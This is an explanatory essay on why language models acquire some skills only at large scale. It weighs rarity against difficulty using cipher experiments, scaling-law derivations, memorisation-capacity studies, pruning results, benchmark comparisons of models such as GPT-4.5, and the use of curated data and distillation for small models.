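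Composition also can't explain everything that models learn late. They learn facts like the name of an obscure goalkeeper late because those facts are rare, not because they build on a long chain of other skills. Composition is a better explanation for procedures, since writing a long proof or a large program requires many simpler abilities. Models probably learn some of these procedures late because they lack those abilities, but the share is unknown.

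If a skill is late only because it is rare, developers can bring it forward by adding more examples, but if it is late because a part is missing, teaching that part may be more efficient. Minniti and colleagues did something similar with their number-naming network, which made many mistakes on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. When they added training targets for the intermediate steps, accuracy on such numbers rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. They could do this because they had written out every step of the procedure, which nobody can yet do for most of the skills that language models learn late.

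## Can rarity and difficulty be told apart?

Researchers can separate rarity from difficulty in artificial tasks, and both affect what a model learns and how well it performs. In ordinary text the two occur together so often that nobody has yet separated them for the skills that only the largest models have.

Rarity and difficulty are hard to tell apart because a skill that combines others is usually both harder and rarer than they are. Suppose each of three skills is needed for one token in a hundred, independently of the others. Then one token in 10,000 needs any given pair, and one in a million needs all three. The combined skill is 10,000 times rarer than any one of its parts, so if only a large model learns it, either its rarity or its difficulty could be the reason.

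Real skills aren't independent, though. If one token in 100 needs the first skill, half of those also need a second, and half of those need a third, then one token in 400 needs all three. A skill can therefore combine several others without being very rare, and the rarity and difficulty accounts make different predictions about such skills.

Knowing when a model learned a skill isn't enough to tell whether rarity or difficulty delayed it. Minniti and colleagues proposed a rule for learning times in which doubling a skill's difficulty has the same effect as halving its frequency. To separate the two, an experiment has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

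### Equal difficulty, different frequency

Minniti and colleagues separated rarity from difficulty by training a network on 64 two-bit parity tasks that were equally complex but varied in frequency. The network learned the more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They paired common tasks with rare ones that seemed to be no more complex. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, so it often appears in explanations of ciphers, while a shift of two is rare. These were some of GPT-4's scores when it had to answer without working through the steps:

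| Task | Common version | Score | Rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join one letter from each word | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit, 9/5 x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin, ending in "-ay" | 39% | Invented version, ending in "-uv" | 13% |

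GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that sorting backwards isn't inherently harder than sorting forwards. Web text mentions those two orders about equally often, but it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

The cipher results are also weak evidence about the order in which models learn skills. In the web text that the researchers checked, the three most common shifts were 13, 3 and 1. People use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on that shift and zero on the other 24. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on all three common shifts and below 3% on the rest. So GPT-4 had added the next two most common ciphers, as the quantization model would predict.

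GPT-4's performance didn't match frequency exactly. It did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which was by far the most common. *Embers of Autoregression* suggests that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of forums and tutorials.

Treating the ciphers as equally hard has a more serious problem. They are equally hard for someone who counts along the alphabet, but a model may not be counting. It could decode a shift of 13 by memorising that A goes with N, B with O and so on. It would then need a separate list for each shift, and its failure on a shift of two would reflect a missing fact rather than a missing procedure. Language models are already known to learn rare facts late, so this result would add little.

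### More steps but more practice

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the same ciphers to measure the effects of rarity and difficulty together. They asked GPT-4 to decode single words, writing out each letter before giving its answer, a method called chain of thought. A shift of 25 is easy to undo because moving one place forward is the same as moving 25 places back. A shift of 13 needs the most counting, since it is 13 places in either direction, but it is also the most common shift.

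Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as one would expect if each counting step could introduce an error. But accuracy jumped at a shift of 13. In a statistical analysis of all 25 shifts, frequency and the number of steps each had a significant effect. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

The researchers' counts for shifts of 4 and 13 suggest how the two effects differ. They tested 100 likely words, such as "shrines", and 100 nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw":

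| | Shift of 4 | Shift of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Places to count for each letter | 4 | 13 |
| Likely words: every written letter correct | 26% | 16% |
| Likely words: final answer correct | 53% | 70% |
| Nonsense strings: every written letter correct | 21% | 16% |
| Nonsense strings: final answer correct | 8% | 26% |

On the cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 made mistakes more often in the letters it wrote out but got more of the final answers right. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it could either use those letters or, because it had seen that cipher so often, go straight from the coded word to the original. Difficulty seems to have made the written procedure less reliable, while the cipher's frequency let the model reach the answer without relying on it.

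GPT-4 also did almost perfectly on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. So it could do the reasoning the ciphers required but had trouble applying it to letters. However, these experiments tested finished models, so they show what affects a model's accuracy but not whether rarity or difficulty delayed its learning.

### A model that works through the steps

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The model scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

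Scores this close to 100% can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", and it again sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. They also compared the common cipher, which shifts letters by 13, with one that shifts them by 12. o1 scored about the same on both when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but it did better on the common cipher when the message was less likely.

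Rare tasks sometimes took more work even where accuracy was equal. The model used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common versions, but almost the same number on both versions in the other three pairs of tasks.

This suggests that rarity matters less when a model can do an unfamiliar task by combining familiar steps. The model has to know the alphabet and how to pick out a letter, but it doesn't need many examples of second-letter acronyms. The extra computation makes up for some of the missing examples. But o1-preview dates from September 2024, and later reasoning models may no longer show a gap even on the harder versions.

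### How often does a model practise a procedure?

How often a task appears in the training text may differ from how often a model practises the skill behind it. Ruis and colleagues (2024) traced language models' answers to training documents that influenced them. Factual answers depended on a few specific documents, while answers to reasoning questions drew on many documents that demonstrated a procedure.

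For example, a model may never have seen a particular equation but have read thousands of pages that solve similar ones. The skill would look extremely rare if we counted only that equation, but might look fairly common if we counted every page that uses the method. If the method is common and a model still learns it late, difficulty becomes a more plausible explanation.

Researchers can avoid this counting problem by generating text from known rules, as Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart did with their layered artificial data. They could make some rules rarer without changing the number of layers. They found that the long-run rate of next-token learning depended on the structure of the rules, not their rarity.

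### Using words from further back

A third account explains the scaling curve without ranking skills by rarity or difficulty. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that more training text lets a model use words from further back in the context. They use two measured properties of language to predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows.

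One property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. If the tokens are n places apart, the strength of the link falls roughly as n^−β. In a sample of P tokens, some words will also appear together by chance, and this random noise shrinks as P^−1/2. A model can learn from a link only if it stands out from the noise. The greatest useful distance, n*, is therefore where the two are equal:

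n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much the preceding text helps. With n tokens of it, the uncertainty about the next token is above its eventual floor by an amount that falls as n^−γ. Suppose a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within its useful distance. Then its remaining reducible loss comes mostly from text that is too far away, and substituting n* for n gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

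The researchers measured these exponents in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last row of this table follows from their figures:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (how fast links weaken with distance) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ (how fast uncertainty falls with context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent for text, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
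| Increase in useful distance from 10 times the text | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |

They then trained small models on different amounts of each collection, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. The match is impressive because the formula has no constants they could have adjusted to fit the loss curves. Researchers using the quantization model, by contrast, usually have to infer α from the loss they are trying to explain.

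However, the test depended partly on trained models. There are too many possible passages to estimate γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from how much the models they trained on the most data improved when given longer contexts. Several types of model gave similar values, which makes it more likely that γ describes the text and not a particular network.

They also checked the mechanism more directly by measuring the loss with different amounts of preceding text. If each distance becomes useful only after a certain amount of training, the curves for different distances should have the same shape once adjusted for that threshold, and they nearly did. With up to 12 tokens of context, the avoidable loss fell faster than the overall prediction, as it should if models quickly learn to use nearby words.

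### Are later gains long-range?

In these experiments, the later gains came largely from using more distant text. But even with the most training data, the useful distance was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences at most. Modern language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in over 100,000 at once.

The same exponents may not apply at that scale. In WikiText, the links between tokens more than about 32 tokens apart already followed a different trend, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated β from shorter distances only. The theory also covers only cases where text is scarce, so it doesn't explain what a larger model gains from the same text.

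The predicted exponents are well below the 0.366 for text in the corrected Chinchilla fit. The comparison is imperfect, because the training data were different and the new fits treated the loss as a power law without first subtracting a floor. Still, the theory has not yet explained the best-known scaling law.

Long-range dependence could also be another form of rarity or difficulty. The same weak average link between distant words could arise because distant text helps very slightly almost everywhere, perhaps by revealing a document's subject, or because it helps a great deal in a few places, such as the page of a detective novel that names the culprit.

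Cagnetta and colleagues note that a hidden hierarchy in language, with words inside phrases and phrases inside larger structures, could explain why links in text weaken with distance as a power law. If so, a model that uses more distant text may also be learning higher levels of that hierarchy. The theory describes where in the text the useful information is, but that information might be hard for a model to use for several reasons.

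### Rare mechanisms or hard ones?

Michaud describes two pictures of what scale adds inside a network. In one, larger networks have extra mechanisms that they use ever more rarely. In the other, the extra mechanisms are often useful but too hard for smaller networks to learn. He guesses that both occur.

The best-known small example of a common but difficult mechanism is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. This is useful throughout ordinary text because names and phrases repeat, but it usually requires parts of two layers of the network to work together. Olsson and others, cited by Minniti and colleagues, found in 2022 that induction heads emerge together with a jump in the model's ability to learn from its context. But even fairly small models learn induction heads, so they don't show what the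 largest models add.

Scaling exponents can't decide between the two pictures. Minniti and colleagues extended the quantization model to let skills further down the list take more parameters or need a different number of examples. If the parameters needed for the k-th skill grow as k^u, and the examples needed grow as k^v, then

exponent for parameters = α/(1+u)

exponent for text = α/(1+α+v)

They tested these formulas only on artificial tasks with u and v set to zero, where every skill costs the same. But the general version shows how little the exponents reveal. The corrected Chinchilla fit provides two numbers, 0.348 and 0.366, while the formulas have three unknowns. These two very different worlds would both give exactly those exponents:

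| The 1,000th skill compared with the 100th | Later skills are only rarer | Later skills are rarer and harder |
|---|---|---|
| Value of α | 0.348 | 0.577 |
| How much rarer it is | 22 times | 38 times |
| Parameters it needs | The same | 4.6 times as many |
| Examples it needs | 40% as many | The same |

In the left-hand column, the model needs fewer examples of each later skill, perhaps because it has already learned so much about the surrounding language. In the right-hand column, it needs as many examples as before, but each later skill takes up more of the network. Many other combinations would fit equally well. Measuring the two exponents more precisely wouldn't help, because a third number is missing.

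### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could get that third number by adding invented skills to ordinary training text. They might make up 30 code tables, each replacing every letter with another, and include enough simple examples for even the smallest model to learn every table. Other passages would contain problems that require applying several tables in a row. The number of tables applied would set a problem's difficulty, and the researchers could separately choose how often problems of each difficulty appear.

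The tables would have to change from passage to passage. A fixed sequence of four tables is equivalent to a single table, so a network could memorise that table and avoid the longer calculation. With 30 tables, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four, too many for a small model to memorise easily. Every answer would be a single letter, so learning a long sequence would save the same number of bits per use as learning a short one. The models would also have to answer immediately, because writing out the intermediate letters would turn a deep task into several shallow ones.

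The researchers would train models of several sizes on data in which sequences of two, three or four tables appear on one token in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Each combination of length and frequency would need its own training runs, because practice with long sequences might help with short ones. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether a result was due to chance.

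If only rarity matters, equally common sequences should become learnable at the same model size, however many tables they use. If difficulty matters much more, models should learn the rarest two-table sequences before the most common four-table ones. The result would more likely fall between these extremes, in which case it would show how many times more common a skill must be to make up for each extra step.

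That would measure the effects of rarity and difficulty, but it wouldn't show which of them is responsible for the late skills in natural text. To find out, researchers would need to identify the mechanisms that a large model has and a smaller one lacks, and count how often the large model uses each on ordinary text. If it uses them far less often than the mechanisms the two models share, rarity is the likelier explanation. If it uses them just as often, the smaller model had plenty of chances to learn them, so something about them must have been too hard for it.

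## What do larger models gain when the training data stay the same?

Larger models trained on the same text mainly gain knowledge. They recall many more facts than smaller models but are only slightly better at using information supplied in the prompt. They often reason better too, but that gain is harder to attribute to size, because newer models also reason better than older ones of the same size, and in one artificial setting extra size stopped helping beyond a certain point.

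### How much a network can store

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much knowledge networks can store by training them on controlled sets of facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. The paper estimates that this is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

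Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits. They trained networks on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorising. Their figure covers all stored information, while the 2-bit figure covers only facts that a model can retrieve, so the two needn't agree.

Both figures imply that a model with ten times as many parameters can store ten times as much information. This table uses an invented figure of 50 bits per fact. Li estimates that a founding year alone takes about 9 bits, since there are around 500 plausible years, and a model also has to store which institution the year belongs to.

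| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 14 billion bits | 140 billion bits |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 25 billion bits | 252 billion bits |
| Facts held, at 2 bits per parameter | 280 million | 2.8 billion |

The extra facts a larger model learns improve prediction less because they are rarer. In the quantization model with α at 0.34, a network with ten times the capacity removes 54% of the reducible loss if training text is unlimited. If the text stays the same, the larger model can add only the facts that appear often enough for it to learn. Once it has learned those, extra capacity doesn't help it learn more facts.

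Large models usually have far too little capacity to memorize all their training text. Chinchilla's loss was about 1.97 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token, which is about 4 trillion bits over its 1.4 trillion training tokens. It would have had to store roughly that much to reproduce the text word for word. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, it had room for about 6% of that, and a model ten times as large would have had room for 63%. These percentages are rough because the largest network they trained had only 1.5 billion parameters.

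Morris and colleagues also found that networks memorised their training data until they reached capacity, and only then began to generalise. If large models do the same, making a model bigger without giving it more text could make it less likely to learn general rules.

### What survives when a model shrinks

In 2023, researchers approached the question from the other direction, by making models smaller. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned finished models, which means deleting the connections that matter least to a network's output. They used four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how much they could delete before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value:

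| Task | Where the answer comes from | Share they could delete |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Memory | 30% |
| Questions about a database of general facts | Memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant passage | Prompt or memory | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a relevant passage | Prompt or memory | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the real answer | Prompt | 70% |
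| Inferring a simple sorting rule from 32 examples | Prompt | 60% |
| Inferring a decision tree from 32 examples | Prompt | 70% |

In the last two tasks, each example paired four random whole numbers with a label, and the model had to label a new set of numbers. Pruning did little harm even when each example had so many numbers that the models could barely do the task. So the models didn't keep this ability just because the tasks were easy.

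Jin and colleagues also compared models from the OPT family, all trained on the same number of tokens, because damaging a trained network isn't the same as training a smaller one. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter model with the 13-billion one reduced accuracy by more than 5% on questions the models had to answer from memory. When the prompt contained a relevant passage, even the 6.7-billion model's accuracy stayed within 5% of the 30-billion model's. According to the paper's abstract, recall suffers when either method reduces model size by more than 30%. The OPT comparison can't confirm that exact threshold, because the 13-billion model is 57% smaller than the 30-billion one.

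The researchers suggest that the space needed to store facts grows with the number of independent facts, while one general method can handle many kinds of examples in a prompt. That would explain the pattern, but copying an answer from a passage or inferring a sorting rule is much simpler than writing a long proof. The results therefore show only that some procedures take up little of a network.

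### Knowledge and code on the same budget

On a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge and programming require different balances between model size and amount of text. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine compute budgets, starting at 6 × 10^18 operations, and measured the loss on correct answers in 19 datasets.

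The best model size for knowledge questions was larger than the usual scaling law predicts, while for code it was smaller, with more training text. One possible reason was the mix of training text, of which about 58% was rich in facts and only 20% was code. When the researchers increased the share of code, the best model size for code rose, so the mix did matter. But when knowledge and code had equal shares of the training text, the best model size was still larger for knowledge. The researchers suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

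The larger models did better on knowledge questions even though they were trained on less text, which presumably contained each fact fewer times. This suggests that the smaller models were limited more by their size than by a lack of examples, at least for facts common enough to appear in quizzes.

Rarity may also explain some differences within programming. Tests that covered more programming languages, including less common ones, seemed to favour larger models than tests of Python alone did. Roberts and colleagues suggest that small models can't compress the rarer languages well, though they didn't design the experiment to test this. They also varied the mix only on the smallest budget. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, although programming also requires knowledge of languages and software libraries.

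### When more size stops helping reasoning

In at least one case, medium-sized models reason best. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained networks on lists of linked facts and tested them on unseen facts that followed from those lists. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The networks had to choose from ten answers without writing out any steps.

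One list contained 310,116 facts about 14,505 people, places and other entities. Larger networks always had a lower loss on the training facts, but the loss on unseen facts fell with size up to a point and then rose again after long training. The pattern was clearest when the researchers replaced names with random numbers, and noisier when they used ordinary sentences.

The larger networks could still reason, and they could match the best result if training stopped early enough. With more training they overfitted, which means they fitted the training facts more closely but did worse on new ones. Each training step used 1,024 facts, so a run of 10,000 steps, the length of most of the later experiments, would go through the list of training facts about 33 times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text far fewer times, so they may not overfit in this way.

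When the data were more complex, a network had to be larger to reason as well as possible. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by the uncertainty in following links from one fact to another, and found that a network could handle at most about 0.008 bits of this uncertainty per parameter. That is 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter for stored facts, but the two figures measure different things, so reasoning doesn't necessarily need 250 times as many parameters as memory. Natural language may be complex enough that even today's largest models would reason better if they were bigger.

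Two studies from 2026 suggest that larger language models gain more than facts. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) found that, in two families of models trained to reason, the larger ones were consistently more accurate on reasoning tests. It credits this mainly to reasoning guided by a problem's constraints. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that a ninefold increase in parameters reorganised how models represent reasoning internally, with effects that varied widely by subject. Neither finding is conclusive, because models in a family can differ in later training as well as size, and a change in internal organisation isn't necessarily an improvement.

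### GPT-4.5

The best-known public test of a much larger pretraining run is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model for chat so far. It answered without a long chain of thought. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with the earlier GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. The last column of this table is calculated from those scores:

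| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Reduction in failures, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 39% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 38% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 30% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 12% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 11% |

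GPT-4.5 improved at more than recalling facts. Its score in a mathematics competition almost quadrupled to 36.7%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so it solved 11. It improved much less at programming.

The division between facts and reasoning is sharper when GPT-4.5 is compared with o3-mini, which solved more than twice as many of the mathematics problems but correctly answered less than a quarter as many of the factual questions. Training a model to reason therefore improved its mathematics much more than the GPT-4.5 scale-up did, but it didn't give o3-mini the factual knowledge that GPT-4.5 had.

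The figures can't show how much of GPT-4.5's improvement came from its size. OpenAI attributes the improvement to more compute, more data, and changes to the model's architecture and training method. After pretraining, OpenAI also used new techniques that relied on data from smaller models. GPT-4.5 could have known more facts because it had more room to store them, because it was trained on more text, or both. OpenAI didn't publish the number of parameters, though Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of as many as 4 or 5 trillion.

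### Recall and size in newer models

Models with published sizes provide better evidence. On Li's 2026 test of obscure facts, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but this number depends heavily on how Li built the test. He sorted the questions into seven equally weighted grades of obscurity, based on which of six reference models could answer them. The first five reference models had between 0.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and each was on average 6.7 times as large as the one before. A tenfold increase should therefore move a model up about 1.2 grades, or 17 points. Most models from other developers followed the same trend, which the design didn't guarantee.

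Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, which helps separate the effects of storage and computation. Among 41 such models, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in Li's scores, compared with 41% for the number used per token. Smith and colleagues also found that recall of scholarly references rose with total size across 28 models, including mixture-of-experts ones. Recall therefore seems to depend more on how much a model can store than on how much it computes for each token.

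Smith and colleagues found that Llama models recalled more than others of the same size, while Gemma and Qwen models recalled less, perhaps because their training data differed. But recall improved with size at a similar rate in each model family.

Reasoning scores depend less on size. Li collected developers' published results and compared how they had changed over time, after adjusting for the number of parameters:

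| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Change per month at a given size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
| MMLU (general academic questions) | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |

A new model would score about 24 points higher on GPQA than one of the same size released a year earlier, but would answer hardly any more SimpleQA questions correctly. Developers have evidently found ways to improve reasoning without adding parameters. The table doesn't show how much extra size would improve reasoning if training methods stayed the same, and some of the rise could come from similar questions in the training data.

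*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested a more demanding kind of recall, using 1,094 questions on obscure subjects. Sources give more than one answer to each question. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented answers 5.5% of the time on average, while the best open model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52.4% of the time. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the effect of size. Even the strongest models almost always gave at least one of the answers but often left others out.

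### The largest closed models

Developers of closed models rarely publish how large they are, but Elon Musk said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, cited this figure when it reported that Grok 4 gave the most correct answers on its new knowledge test. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), has 6,000 questions and penalises wrong guesses. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, was the least likely to guess when it didn't know the answer, so a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge well without knowing the most.

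Some of the more expensive versions of closed models seem to add computation rather than knowledge. In Li's test, the Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions, although GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points higher. Letting models reason before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points in 30 comparisons, but didn't help on the most obscure questions. Reasoning may help a model retrieve stored facts, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

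Li also used the test to estimate the sizes of closed models from what they know. He estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. His estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 was about 236 billion, roughly a quarter of his estimate for the older Opus 4.5. Li attributes the low figure to newer versions refusing to answer more often, which the test counts as not knowing, rather than to a smaller model. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses models' memory of well-known texts instead, and gives only minimum sizes for closed models. Neither method is precise enough to show how much of the difference between two closed models comes from size.

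## Can better data or a larger teacher give a small model the same skills?

Small models can learn many skills that once appeared only in large ones, if developers train them on enough good examples or on the output of a better model. These methods have worked best for mathematics, programming and other tasks whose steps someone can write out. They have worked much less well for facts, and there is little sign that they give a small model everything a much larger one can do.

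These results help explain why some skills appear only in larger models. If a network with 3 billion parameters learns a skill once its training text contains enough examples, the skill doesn't require 300 billion parameters. A failure is weaker evidence, because the small model may have had too few examples or bad ones. A success also doesn't prove that the skill was easy. A network with limited capacity does best to learn the skills that reduce loss most per parameter, so it might learn even a skill that takes many parameters if that skill became common enough in the training text.

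### Moving a skill up the list

Developers want models that can write programs and solve mathematical problems, but ordinary web text is full of forum posts, celebrity news and advertisements. A model trained on it learns to imitate forum posts long before it learns any advanced mathematics, because doing so helps it predict far more tokens. If the training text were mostly mathematics and code, models would learn the skills developers want early, and a much smaller model could learn them.

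If this argument is right, models learn advanced mathematics late because of the mix of text they are trained on, not because it is especially hard for a network to learn. Much of the apparent progress in AI would then come from better data, which would explain why some tiny models now outperform huge ones from a few years ago.

The quantization model shows how large the effect could be. Take the earlier example, with α at 0.34 and a starting network that knows 1,000 skills, and suppose a developer wants the 50,000th skill on the list. The developer adds text until that skill is useful 100 times as often:

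| | On ordinary text | After the hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which the skill helps | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 70,000 |
| Position in the list | 50,000th | About 1,600th |
| Parameters needed, compared with the starting network | 50 times | 1.6 times |
| Text needed | 189 times | 1.9 times |
| Compute needed | About 9,500 times | About 3 times |

Multiplying a skill's frequency by 100 divides its position in the list by 100^(1/1.34), or about 31. The network can therefore be about 31 times smaller and train on 100 times less text, which together reduce the compute by a factor of about 3,100.

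Promoting one skill leaves the others almost as common as before, since even afterwards it helps on only one token in 70,000. But the shares have to add up to 1, so promoting many skills can make the rest much rarer. In this example, the skills beyond the first 1,000 account for 7.9% of tokens. If the developer wants one in a hundred of them, a hundredfold increase raises the share of those skills from 0.08% to 7.9%, and everything else becomes about 8% rarer. If the developer wants one in ten, the same increase raises their share from 0.8% to 79%, and everything else becomes about five times rarer. The network also has no more room than before, so each skill it gains this way displaces another.

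### Textbooks for small models

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to replace scale with better data. The first, phi-1, appeared in June 2023 with 1.3 billion parameters. Microsoft trained it on about 7 billion tokens of web pages chosen for their educational value, plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

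Before it trained on the exercises, which made up less than 3% of its training text, phi-1 solved only 29% of the HumanEval problems. The exercises asked for short functions, as HumanEval does, so practising problems in the same format as the test produced much of the gain. When the researchers removed the exercises most similar to the test problems, over 40% of the total, and retrained the model, it still beat StarCoder.

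Later phi models covered more subjects. *Small but Significant*, a 2025 paper on small models in education, reports that phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, was significantly better at programming than the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and about as good at school mathematics. Phi-2 also easily beat Mistral 7B, a model more than twice its size, in both. But it scored lower than Mistral 7B on MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects (56.7% against 60.1%).

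The difference was much larger for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024. In Microsoft's tests, it did better than GPT-4o, one of its teachers, on advanced science questions and competition mathematics. A student can outperform its teacher because developers can ask the teacher the same question many times and train the student only on the answers that pass a check. But phi-4 correctly answered 3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. Some of that gap arose because Microsoft had trained phi-4 to decline to answer when it was unsure.

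A recent model in the series has 15 billion parameters and can also interpret images. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes it as particularly good at science, mathematics and understanding user interfaces. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision handling everyday vision-language tasks*, it is competitive with much slower models that need at least ten times the compute and tokens. The independent site Windows Report, in *Microsoft’s New Phi-4 Vision 15B Model Decides When to Activate Deep Reasoning*, calls the results mixed, with occasional wins over larger models.

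Counts of training tokens understate how much training went into these models. Windows Report gives about 200 billion tokens for the new model, which started from an existing phi-4 model. Microsoft puts phi-4's training at 400 billion tokens, but that figure appears to count repeated data only once, since Microsoft's 2024 report on phi-4 gave a total of about 10 trillion. None of these counts includes the training of GPT-4o, which helped generate and assess the new model's data.

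### How a student learns from a teacher

Training a small model on the output of a larger one is called distillation, and researchers refer to the two models as student and teacher. In its original form, it works like this:

1. A program gives both models the same passage of text.
2. At each position, the teacher gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The student does the same.
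4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In ordinary pretraining, the target is the token that actually comes next. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities, and the student's loss at each position is

−(p_1 log q_1 + p_2 log q_2 + p_3 log q_3 + …)

where p_1 is the probability that the teacher gives to the first token in the vocabulary, q_1 is the student's probability for the same token, and so on. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

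Suppose a passage begins "The patient had a fever and a", and the teacher gives "cough" a probability of 45%, "rash" 20% and "headache" 15%. If the passage continues with "rash", ordinary training pushes the student towards "rash" and away from everything else. Training on the teacher's probabilities also teaches the student that "cough" is more likely, that "headache" is plausible and that "bicycle" is not. A student trained only on sampled continuations would need about 400 of them to estimate the 20% for "rash" to within about 2 points.

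The forum post *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* argues that training only on a teacher's text throws away the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible words. Researchers call the information in the probabilities of unlikely words "dark knowledge", but they disagree about whether it is the main reason distillation works. Distillation may instead work mainly because the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than single words.

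Developers still often train the student only on text the teacher generates, because companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its full probabilities. This method is also called distillation. In a third version, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it, so the training targets mistakes the student actually makes. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that developers of leading models widely use distillation after pretraining.

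### A faster route to the same limit

The largest controlled study of distillation suggests that a teacher helps a small model learn faster but doesn't raise the limit of what it can learn. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Their law for the student's loss has the form

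L_S = L_T + M × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. M depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the one the student would have reached by ordinary training. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

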